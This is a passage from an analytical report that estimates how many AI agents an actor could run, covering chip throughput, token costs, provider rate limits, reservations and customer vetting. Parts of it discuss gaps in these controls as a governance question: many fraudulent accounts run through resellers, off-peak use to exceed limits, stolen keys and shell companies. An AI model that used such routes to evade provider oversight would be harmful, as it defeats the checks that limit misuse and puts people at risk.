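Such an operator could also run more agents by letting each one write more slowly. Thirty-five tokens per second is a standard for human users who are watching the screen, and an agent that works overnight does not need that speed. At 10 tokens per second each, a rack with enough memory could run three and a half times as many agents, though they would produce no more text in total. The test results fit this. Forkast, a news site, reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 rack at 20 tokens per second,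 and Nvidia reports 61,400 at 30. Both work out to about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt.

The megawatt figures include only the power that the chips draw, and leave out cooling, networking and ordinary processors. A million coding agents at 30 tokens per second would need only about 16 megawatts for the chips.

### Larger models and older chips

The table describes a model that was already behind the frontier when Epoch AI chose it, and the most capable closed models are probably larger. Their developers do not publish model sizes, so Epoch AI uses prices to estimate how much hardware they need. In May 2026, OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 needs nearly four times as much hardware per token as Kimi K2.6.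 A rack would then run about 80 long-context agents, and a million such agents would need 12,600 racks, more than a quarter of the Blackwell stock at the end of 2025.

The largest models may need even more computing power. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on one standard server of B200 chips. Quilici and colleagues use it as a stand-in for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, which they believe are about the same size, though Anthropic has not confirmed this.

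The age of the chips can matter more than the size of the model. In the Artificial Analysis test, an H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, ran 1.4 agents, while a GB300 ran 57.5. At those rates, a million agents would need about 17,000 GB300s or more than 700,000 H200s. Artificial Analysis configured the H200 system without Nvidia's help and cautions that better tuning might improve the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro also fits poorly in the H200's smaller memory, so a smaller model would narrow the gap.

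H100-equivalents reflect little of this difference. The H200 performs as many operations per second as the H100, and *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts the B200 at 2.5 times as many. By that count, one Blackwell chip should be worth two or three H200s. For running a large model with long contexts, it may be worth ten times that, because it has more memory, handles low-precision numbers faster and is closely linked to the 71 other chips in its rack.

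### The cost of a day's running

An agent that writes 35 tokens per second without pause produces about 3 million tokens a day. A thousand of them produce 3 billion. If they read 25 tokens for each one they write, they also read 75 billion tokens a day. Most providers also charge for input, though much less when it is cached.

Epoch AI calculates that $300 bought about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, at May 2026 list prices. The $300 also covers the input, with 25 input tokens for each output token and 80 per cent of the input cached. The total price per million output tokens is therefore $60 for Opus 4.7 and $12 for Kimi K2.6, and the output itself accounts for $4 of Kimi K2.6's $12.

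| Agents writing without pause | Cost per day, Kimi K2.6 | Cost per day, Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $36 | $180 |
| 1,000 | $36,000 | $180,000 |
| 100,000 | $3.6 million | $18 million |
| 1 million | $36 million | $180 million |

A medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could therefore afford to run a thousand agents, at least for a few days. A million agents running on Opus 4.7 would cost about $66 billion a year, which few organisations other than governments and the largest technology companies could pay.

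A working agent could need less or more computing power than this. Agents that wait for tools half of the time need half as much. But the recorded Claude Code sessions had a much higher ratio of input to output. Going by their medians, the agents read about 200 tokens for each one they wrote, which would multiply the computing power needed per output token several times, even with nearly all of the input cached.

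Some companies already buy tokens on this scale. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on them, enough for one or two Opus 4.7 agents working around the clock. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If 25 out of every 26 were input tokens, the rest would equal the output of about 25,000 agents writing nonstop.

In theory, buying the hardware looks far cheaper than buying tokens. Dean estimates that owning a B200 chip costs about $50,000. At that price, the 280 racks that can run a million agents with 25,000 tokens of context each would cost about $1 billion, the same as four weeks of Kimi K2.6 tokens for those agents.

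That comparison probably overstates the savings from running one's own chips, especially if Moonshot sells close to cost. A provider pays for racks that are half idle at night, and Moonshot may be using older chips that serve far fewer agents. Epoch AI's figures for a full rack may also be too high. But an actor with enough work to keep its own chips busy all day has a strong reason to buy or rent them instead of paying by the token, if it can get them and an open-weight model is good enough for its work.

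### Estimates of AI populations

Published estimates of how many AI workers or copies could exist at once range from about 100,000 to hundreds of millions. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about what to count.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, measures the amount of work AI can do, and first estimates how many tokens OpenAI's models processed in a day. One estimate uses hardware. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference, enough for some 10^25 operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token for GPT-5, that comes to between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. The other estimate uses ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day, which implies about 20 trillion tokens with an allowance for API customers. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

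Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at roughly 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by this figure gives 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a token of human thought. In METR's tests of software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a job that takes a person an hour, which scales to between 800,000 and 8 million for an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

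These count as workers only for tasks the model can do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, however much hardware it had.

The estimate is easy to confuse with a count of agents, because 19 trillion tokens a day is also what 6.3 million agents would write at 35 tokens per second. However, a large part of the 19 trillion may have been input. If the ratio of input to output were 25 to 1, as for coding agents, the total would correspond to about 240,000 agents writing continuously. An agent is also not equivalent to a worker. An agent that writes all day and night produces 3 million tokens, which on the METR measure is between 40 per cent of one person's working day and nearly four working days.

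The table of agents per rack offers another check. If each Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s, OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents would correspond to about 2,700 Blackwell racks. Those racks could run 32 million agents with 8,000 tokens of input each, 9.5 million with 25,000, or 800,000 with 128,000, so context length alone changes the estimate by a factor of forty. The real number would have been lower because some of OpenAI's chips were older.

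Some earlier estimates compared the hardware with the human brain instead. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, 10^25 operations a day would match only about 100,000 brains, far below Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million. Epoch AI calls both methods highly uncertain. The number of operations a brain performs is hard to estimate, and it isn't directly related to how much computation a language model needs to finish a task. GPT-5 might translate a text with far less computation than a human translator's brain uses, but fail at some other job even with far more computation than a brain would use.

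Another shortcut is to assume that a developer will run its new model on the same chips that trained it. If training took 3 × 10^25 operations over 115 days, the chips must have performed about 3 × 10^18 operations per second. If the finished model needs 10^12 operations per token, the same chips could produce 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second or 86,000 at 35. This method requires very little information, but it assumes that the chips are as efficient when running a model as when training one. In its 2025 estimate, Epoch AI assumed an efficiency of only 5 to 30 per cent for inference, based partly on its estimates for the open-weight models Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. The method also leaves out any chips that the developer did not use for training.

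Dean's forecast, like Epoch AI's 2026 model, starts from memory and bandwidth, but it covers hardware that did not yet exist. It supports *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Dean imagines a leading company with a 10-trillion-parameter model and specialised inference chips, each about sixty times the size of an H100.

The weights would take up 5 of the 17.8 terabytes of memory on one such chip. After a reserve for other uses, 11 terabytes would remain for caches, which Dean calculates is enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. A thousand chips could then run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If the company wanted faster copies instead, it could split the model across groups of ten chips and run only ten copies on each group. The thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each.

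Each copy would be thirty times as fast, but the company would have only 1/440 as many, and its total output would fall from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.4 million. Very fast agents need more computing power per token because the chips load the same weights for a few copies instead of hundreds. For early 2027, Dean expected a compromise of 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second, which would take 6 per cent of the company's computing power. Each would write as much as six or seven of the agents in the table.

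## How providers ration and reserve capacity

Model and cloud providers limit how much each customer can use, so an actor with enough money for a thousand agents may still be unable to start them. Customers who want certainty can pay to reserve capacity. They can reserve throughput on a hosted model, where the provider commits to supplying a set number of tokens per minute, or reserve chips and run their own model.

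### Usage tiers and rate limits

Most customers reserve nothing and pay for each token they use. The provider applies a rate limit, a cap on the requests or tokens an account may use per minute. The late November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens, and Anthropic rejects requests once a customer exceeds any of them. The allowance refills continuously, so a limit of 60 requests per minute may be enforced as one request per second. The limits cover the whole organisation, so giving each employee a separate API key doesn't raise them.

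The limits depend on the customer's usage tier. Anthropic assigns customers to its Start, Build and Scale tiers by usage history and account standing. These tiers also cap monthly spending, at $500, $1,000 and $200,000 respectively. Customers who need more can negotiate a Custom tier, which has no monthly cap. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes three paid tiers called Build, Launch and Grow. OpenAI automatically upgrades an account to these tiers when its total credit purchases reach $5, $100 and $500 respectively.

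Anthropic's input limit for current models excludes cached tokens, which make up most of what an agent reads. OpenAI counts them, so an agent with a long context uses up its allowance there much faster.

Anthropic caps how much subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee can use Claude Code in any five-hour period. Until May 2026, it also lowered the cap at peak hours for some of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

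### How many agents the limits allow

Suppose that an agent makes four requests per minute. Each has 25,000 tokens of input, of which 20,000 are already in the cache, and produces 500 tokens of output. The agent therefore uses 20,000 uncached input tokens and 2,000 output tokens per minute, and writes at close to the 35 tokens per second assumed earlier. If R, I and O are the limits on requests, uncached input and output per minute, the number of agents a customer can run is the smallest of three numbers:

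min(R / 4, I / 20,000, O / 2,000)

In May 2026, Anthropic's documented rate limits ranged from 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute in the lowest tier to 4,000 requests and, for some models, 10 million input tokens per minute in the highest. In the lowest tier, the request limit would have allowed 12 agents, but the input limit allowed only one. In the highest, the request limit would have allowed 1,000 agents and the input limit 500. According to MindStudio, which sells tools for building agents, developers worried about the 30,000-token limit often had their software send requests one after another instead of in parallel.

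By November the bottom tier had become far more generous. These are the numbers for Claude Opus 5.5:

| Anthropic tier | Agents allowed by requests | By uncached input | By output | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | $500 |
| Build | 2,500 | 250 | 500 | $1,000 |
| Scale | 3,250 | 500 | 1,000 | $200,000 |

Uncached input is still the tightest of the three rate limits. The bottom tier now allows 100 agents instead of one, while the top tier still allows 500. Fable 5.2 has lower limits of 25 agents in the Start tier and 200 in the Scale tier. But Anthropic sets separate limits for Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and the older Opus 4 models, so a Scale customer who mixes them could run 1,500 agents.

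Over a month, the spending cap matters more than the rate limits. If each agent cost $180 a day, as the continuously writing Opus 4.7 agents did above, 100 agents would use up the Start tier's monthly cap in 40 minutes, and 500 agents would use up the Scale tier's in a little over two days.

The same calculation for Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, has to include cached input. With 25,000 tokens of context, each agent uses 100,000 tokens of its allowance per minute. With 88,000, the median in the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed, it uses 352,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 description of the model, lists prices per million tokens of $12.50 for input added to the cache, $1 for input read from the cache, and $50 for output. At those prices, an agent with 25,000 tokens of context would cost about 43 cents per minute, or $620 a day.

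| OpenAI tier | Credit purchases needed | Agents with 25,000 tokens of context | Agents with 88,000 tokens | Monthly spending cap | Time until 25,000-token agents reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | 10 | 2 | $500 | 2 hours |
| Launch | $100 | 40 | 11 | $5,000 | 5 hours |
| Grow | $500 | 400 | 113 | $200,000 | 19 hours |

A Grow customer could therefore run 400 Astra agents for most of a day, or about 11 for a whole month.

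Agents whose work isn't urgent can avoid the per-minute limits by using batch processing, in which the provider answers requests when it has spare capacity. An agent can submit one request, wait for the answer, and then submit the next. Anthropic lets a Scale customer queue up to 500,000 requests, so in principle 500,000 agents could be waiting at once. However, each agent would have to wait in the queue at every step, and the monthly spending cap would still apply.

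Some providers also limit the number of agents directly. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, offers AgentCore, a service that runs the scaffolding and tools around a model. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* sets a default of 5,000 active sessions per account in each of two US regions and 2,500 in every other region. An account can start 25 sessions per second, so it could reach 5,000 in 200 seconds. AWS raises both limits on request. A customer can also run its scaffolding elsewhere, so the session cap limits its use of AgentCore more than the total number of agents it can run.

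### Paid reservations on hosted models

Staying within a rate limit does not guarantee service. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums and promises no minimum. Chen (2026), writing for the software company Respan, notes that Anthropic also turns requests away when its capacity is full, whatever the customer's tier. Customers who can't accept this can pay for reserved throughput.

OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* prices reserved capacity in dollars per minute. A customer that reserves $2 per minute on a model can use $2 worth at list prices every minute, even during peak demand, and pays the ordinary rate for anything more. The reservation is in addition to the customer's rate limits. A thousand of the Astra agents described above would need $430 per minute, or about $19 million over 30 days. OpenAI sells these reservations only to enterprise customers, through its sales team.

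Anthropic's equivalent is its Priority Tier. The customer commits to a period, a model, and a number of input and output tokens per minute, according to Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits*.

Customers can also reserve Anthropic's models through Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models. AWS offers terms of one or three months at a fixed price per thousand tokens per minute (*Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5*, 2026). Customers arrange reservations through their AWS account team. The smallest reservation is 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens per minute, according to *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* on the personal blog Barking Iguana. That is enough for five of the agents described above, if cached input doesn't count toward the limit.

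Bedrock customers who don't want a commitment can pay 75 per cent more per token to have their requests served first, or 50 per cent less if they accept a longer wait. AWS recommends the cheaper option for work that isn't urgent, including agents' multi-step tasks.

Google calls its reservations provisioned throughput and sells them in units. The number of tokens a unit supplies depends on the model. Customers pay a fixed price for each unit even if they don't use it, according to nOps, a company that helps customers manage cloud costs. Terms run from a week to a year, though Google offers the one-week term only for some models. Customers can order standard units through Google's website without a salesperson. Microsoft sells similar reservations on its Azure cloud as provisioned throughput units.

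### Renting chips

An actor with an open-weight model can rent chips instead. The simplest arrangement is on-demand rental, in which the customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time. But the provider may have no chips free, and it usually gives a new account little or no quota for the most powerful machines until the customer asks for more.

Spot rental is cheaper because the provider can take the chips back at short notice. Such interruptions are a serious problem for a training run spread over thousands of chips, but less so for agents. Another machine can load an agent's history and continue, although it has to rebuild the cache.

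Short fixed blocks give customers certain access to chips without a long contract. When AWS introduced Capacity Blocks in 2023, customers could book up to 64 machines with eight chips each (512 chips in total) for up to two weeks, and paid in advance. AWS later allowed longer bookings. At the rates Artificial Analysis measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 512 H200s could run about 700 agents, while 512 GB300s in full racks could run about 29,000.

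A customer that wants tens of thousands of chips generally needs a multi-year contract and has to pay for the chips even when it isn't using them. The cloud provider may have borrowed money to buy them, so it often asks for a deposit and checks whether the customer can afford the payments throughout the contract. This check doesn't assess whether the customer's agents are dangerous.

An actor that rents chips can run far more agents than the hosted tiers allow. One Blackwell rack can run about 3,600 agents with 25,000 tokens of context each on an open-weight model, seven times as many as Anthropic's Scale tier allows on Opus 5.5. The actor has to use a weaker model and needs staff who can run the system, but it faces no rate limit on tokens.

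### Who holds the large reservations

The largest known reservations belong to companies that build frontier models. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts the site's capacity at more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, available within the month. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) adds that Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2 and pays up to $15 billion a year for both, more than it spent on computing power in 2025.

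If every chip in Colossus 1 performed like an H200 in the Artificial Analysis test, the site could run about 300,000 agents. But Epoch AI estimates the site's computing power at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so it must hold some newer chips. If about a quarter of the chips are Blackwells, which would explain Epoch AI's figure, and they perform as well as GB300s did in the test, the site could run about 3 million agents. Both agent counts assume DeepSeek V4 Pro is the model, and Anthropic's models may need more hardware.

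Anthropic could move in quickly because the data centre already existed and its owner no longer needed it. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Musk said his company had already moved its training to Colossus 2. He had earlier called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", but after spending time with its team he wrote that "no one set off my evil detector". The owner's personal impression of the customer therefore seems to have had some influence on one of the largest transfers of computing power to date.

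Most of the other deals depend on data centres and chips that suppliers have yet to deliver. Anthropic has an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026, and another with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for 5 gigawatts starting in 2027. It also has a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia that includes $30 billion of Azure capacity, and in April 2026 it added a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips.

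OpenAI signed deals with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That $50 billion is about 20,000 times the $2.4 million a year that a customer in OpenAI's Grow tier may spend.

### What a newcomer can get

A new customer could reach OpenAI's highest published tier on its first day by buying $500 of credit, because the published terms have no waiting period. But it could not start 400 agents at once. Once a customer uses a million input tokens per minute, OpenAI advises increasing traffic by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes, and may reject requests if traffic grows faster. At that pace, going from 10 agents to 400 takes about two and a half hours. The tier also doesn't guarantee access to every model, because OpenAI decides access separately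 and may require identity checks.

Many new Anthropic customers start in an Evaluation tier, which has lower limits than the Start tier, and their limits rise automatically as they build up a history. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, customers can ask for higher limits once they are using at least half of their current ones. A new customer who wants to run 500 agents therefore has to run smaller numbers first or persuade Anthropic's staff to make an exception.

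Beyond a few hundred agents, a newcomer usually has to talk to a salesperson, either to join Anthropic's Custom tier or to reserve throughput from OpenAI or AWS. Google is an exception for the models it offers on one-week terms. For a few thousand agents running an open-weight model, renting a rack of chips may be quicker, if a cloud company has one free. A newcomer is unlikely to get enough capacity for a million frontier agents on short notice, since even Anthropic had to find a rival with a whole data centre to spare.

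### Rationing as a safety control

Rate limits may not stop strangers from running dangerous numbers of agents, although OpenAI and Anthropic both cite abuse as a reason for them. OpenAI lists abuse first, but its example is someone who floods the service with requests to disrupt it. Its other reasons are fair access and server load. Anthropic says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, manage capacity, reduce accidental overspending and share resources fairly. It adds that low starting limits for new customers help prevent fraud.

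The way providers change their usage limits suggests that scarcity matters more than danger. On the day Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 deal, it doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for most paid plans, removed the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers and raised API limits for its Opus models. Anthropic had learned nothing new about its customers that day, but it was about to have more chips. AWS's *AGENTPERF07-BP02 Implement tenant-aware performance isolation and throttling* advises companies that run shared agent services to let customers exceed their normal limits when the system is quiet. This makes good use of the hardware, but an attacker could also exceed the limits by working at night.

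Limits have also loosened over time. In September 2025, OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit in its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens per minute (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). The lowest tier now allows a million tokens per minute on Astra. OpenAI also halved the payments required for its top tier, from $1,000 in the September 2026 version of its *Rate limits* to $500 two months later. AWS raised its default session cap in the main US regions from 1,000 to 5,000 in July 2026, according to Renascence, a consultancy that publishes news briefings.

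Anthropic is a partial exception because it now looks at usage history and account standing, whereas in 2025 a customer could reach its top tier by spending $400. A good history is harder to acquire quickly, though it mostly shows that a customer has paid its bills and hasn't been caught doing anything wrong. The companies may also have relaxed their rate limits because they rely more on filters and customer checks to stop misuse. If so, looser limits don't necessarily make the overall system less safe, but the limits themselves prevent less misuse.

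Even strict limits would not prevent some of the attacks described earlier. The GTG-1002 spies attacked about thirty organisations. With one agent for each, they would have stayed within the rate limits of Anthropic's current Start tier, although they would soon have reached the $500 monthly cap. Ten attempts would probably be enough to take over AISI's practice network, and those need even fewer agents. The limits are a more serious obstacle to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents. Unless it opened more accounts, a single Scale customer could run that many only by mixing models, and would reach the spending cap after a day or two.

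That delay gives some protection against misuse. An attacker who needs several hundred agents has to increase traffic gradually, which gives the provider's monitoring systems time to detect the attack. One who needs thousands has to request an exception, so the provider's staff have a chance to ask what the agents are for. The limits also restrict what a thief can do with a stolen key, although a key stolen from a large customer comes with that customer's high limits and good history.

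The provider also keeps records of the account, its payments and its token use, which investigators can examine later. Such records are hard to turn into oversight. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that major providers already use the technology behind fifteen of them. He judged them ready for use only against users of low to medium capability, and only if the company running the model cooperates. Customer checks designed for training runs deal with a few large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas a model provider receives enormous numbers of small requests, many of them written by software. Traffic from a legitimate company with 400 agents may look much like traffic from an attacker with the same number.

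## How model providers vet customers

An account's traffic may reveal little about its owner's intentions, so providers also try to find out who the owner is. They ask little of most customers and reserve closer checks mainly for the newest models and computer security work, so an ordinary customer may never face one.

### Payment and identity

A new customer usually registers with an email address, a phone number and a payment card. These requirements make it harder to open many accounts, but they don't establish who will use them.

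OpenAI requires customers to verify their identity before they can use its newest models, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the analyst Litan points out that OpenAI verifies the organisation, not its individual users. An approved organisation can therefore give access to all its staff and to as many agents as its rate limits allow. The choice of model triggers the check, so a customer with one agent faces the same requirement as a customer with 400.

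Anthropic's published rules are vaguer. Ansari, who surveyed providers' documentation in May 2026, found that Anthropic's privacy policy provides in "certain circumstances" for age checks and the collection of identity documents and biometric data.

Google and AWS sell hosted models to customers who already have a cloud account. Both can record which account sent each request, and the customer's administrators decide which employees and programs may use a model. Ansari distinguishes this kind of authentication from full know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A valid login shows which account sent a request, but not who controls the company that owns the account.

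Providers know even less about the people who use products built on their models. OpenAI advises companies that build these products to know their own customers, but Ansari notes that OpenAI leaves this entirely to the companies. One verified company may therefore pass on requests from thousands of people OpenAI has never checked.

### Country and ownership bans

OpenAI serves only customers in countries it lists as supported. Anthropic also looks at who owns the customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that, for national security reasons, the company does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

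A provider can roughly check a customer's location from its internet address and payment details. Ownership is harder to check because a subsidiary abroad may have a local address, local staff and a local bank card. The provider has to identify the parent company, a problem banks also face when they look for beneficial owners.

Both bans apply from the first request, however many agents the customer wants to run. Enforcing them depends on customers buying under their own names, and Anthropic says three Chinese companies did not.

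### OpenAI's trusted access programme

A trusted access programme gives vetted customers models or abilities that the provider withholds from the public. These programmes mainly cover computer security, because attackers and defenders often need the same help. A request to find a flaw in a piece of software could come from its owner or from an attacker, and a filter that checks only the request may refuse both. By August 2026, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

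OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI later added higher tiers for people willing to give more proof that they defend computer systems. The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products.

To get OpenAI's trusted cyber access, individuals must pass a government identity check and know-your-customer (KYC) checks. Since 1 September 2026, they have also needed a passkey held on a physical device, which is much harder to steal than a password. Those without one return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

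Companies and governments apply as organisations. OpenAI's help page on Daybreak lists what it may ask them about:

- the organisation and its security capabilities
- the defensive work it plans to do
- the account it will use for that work
- any further information needed to establish identity or trust.

OpenAI also considers how much the applicant could improve security for others. Buying other products from OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

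Daybreak has two tiers of trusted access. Blue is for work such as analysing malicious software, responding to attacks and checking that a repair works. Red is for authorised attacks on one's own systems and for controlled research on new vulnerabilities. In both, OpenAI loosens the filters that make a model refuse security requests, but not on every model:

| Model | Ordinary customer | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
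|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and earlier supported general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

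Adults can apply for Blue as individuals. Only organisations can apply for Red, though OpenAI has made some exceptions. Reduced refusals are off by default, and an administrator has to turn them on for particular employees or projects.

GPT-5.6 Cyber is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that can find previously unknown flaws and chain several of them into an attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI first verifies the customer's security arrangements, and it accepts requests only from internet addresses the customer has listed in advance. A thief with a copied key would therefore also have to send requests from one of those addresses.

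Blue, the less restricted tier, can give access to the more dangerous system. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access performed best on a test of developing a flaw in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, into a working attack. Agents had up to 300 turns to do this.

Under OpenAI's terms for the programme, the applicant's answers also become part of its contract. If someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, though OpenAI exempts government bodies that cannot legally accept this clause. An established company therefore has a strong financial reason to guard its logins, but a shell company with no assets has little to lose.

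OpenAI also bars Daybreak customers from reselling their access or using it to serve their own customers. Security firms that want to build the models into their products must join a separate partner programme, in which OpenAI's engineers help them build and test the product and its safeguards.

OpenAI treated Astra more cautiously because it was the first model the company placed at the "critical" level for cyber risk. A model at this level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations in September 2026 and planned to release it to paying users within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of "alpha testers" received its full security abilities. They included the US government and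 companies that protect critical infrastructure, Fortune (2026) reported, but OpenAI declined to name them.

OpenAI told Fortune that it would widen this access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the model's behaviour. According to the later help page, OpenAI still limits Astra's reduced refusals to organisations with Red approval, which means it has so far been slower to open up its strongest models than its older ones.

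The programme is a limited safeguard. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the extra information it collects won't prevent all misuse. OpenAI also profits from the customers it approves, and Fortune describes sales to security teams as a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. Approval covers an organisation and certain projects and models. None of the published conditions concerns how many agents the customer runs, so an approved company may run as many agents with reduced refusals as its rate limits permit.

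### Mythos and Google's consent rule

Anthropic limited access to Mythos, the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack. Around 50 organisations could use it, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). This was narrower than OpenAI's approach, in which most customers can use the general models and approval changes what those models will do for them.

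A list of 50 customers is short enough for Anthropic's staff to know each one, but it means thousands of smaller organisations could not use the model to find their own flaws. A short list also doesn't prevent a large deployment, because the organisations on it may be among those best able to pay for one.

Google Cloud, which also sells Anthropic's models, requires customers to accept its Advanced AI Safety Addendum before a project can use designated models, including Mythos, Fable and Opus 4.7 or later. Ansari reports that the addendum provides for Google to keep prompts for 60 days when the work could be used for either attack or defence. Google can also withdraw access. Accepting the addendum doesn't verify the customer's identity, but it does leave a record for investigators.

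### Monitoring and suspension

Once a customer is running agents, the provider can judge the customer by its activity. Anthropic uses automatic classifiers that can block a request or flag an account, and tools to look for coordinated activity across many accounts. OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and replies for 30 days by default to look for abuse. Under its standard terms, Google keeps prompts for 90 days when a classifier flags them as suspicious.

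Providers keep far fewer records on some customers. OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from its logs or have nothing retained at all. Google lets customers apply to opt out of standard prompt logging, and exempts those with a master agreement by default. These arrangements protect trade secrets and personal data. But the companies that negotiate them are probably large, so the customers running the most agents may also be among those that providers can investigate least.

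Anthropic's Safeguards Team can slow, suspend or close an account. Ansari found that Anthropic had not fully published its criteria for these decisions or documented a way to appeal them. A wrongful suspension could stop thousands of agents in the middle of legitimate work, so the team has a reason to be careful about suspending large customers.

None of these checks counts agents, and only a few become stricter as their number grows:

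| Check | What triggers it | Effect of running more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Opening an account and buying credit | More spending can bring higher limits |
| OpenAI's identity check | Use of its newest models | None |
| Country and ownership bans | The customer's location or owner | None |
| Daybreak | Security work and particular models | None |
| Google's consent rule | Particular models | None |
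| Monitoring | Content and patterns of requests | More traffic that a filter might flag |
| Growth limits | A sharp rise in traffic | A slower start |
| Negotiated limits | Demand above the published tiers | Staff may ask what the agents are for |

The last two rows come closest to a check on numbers, but both apply to each customer separately.

### One actor with many accounts

A cap on each account limits an actor only if the provider can tell which accounts belong to that actor. Anthropic's Scale tier allows each account about 500 agents on Opus 5.5, so an actor with ten accounts could run about 5,000 without requesting an exception, and each account would look like a fairly large customer.

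Anthropic's February 2026 account of what it calls distillation attacks shows how large k can become. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing it with Claude, in breach of its terms and its regional ban. Moonshot makes Kimi K2.6, the model used above to estimate how many agents a rack can run.

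Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Much of the traffic came through commercial resellers, one of which controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

The number of accounts is more impressive than the number of exchanges, which averaged only about 670 per account. If an exchange is a single request and an agent makes four per minute, as assumed earlier, 16 million exchanges would take 2,800 agents about a day, or 90 agents about a month. One Scale customer running 500 agents could send that many requests in under six days if Anthropic lifted the monthly spending cap.

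So the companies probably didn't need 24,000 accounts to get enough throughput. Having many accounts would have kept the supply going when Anthropic closed some of them. It would also have helped hide the buyers, since Anthropic would not have sold to them under their own names.

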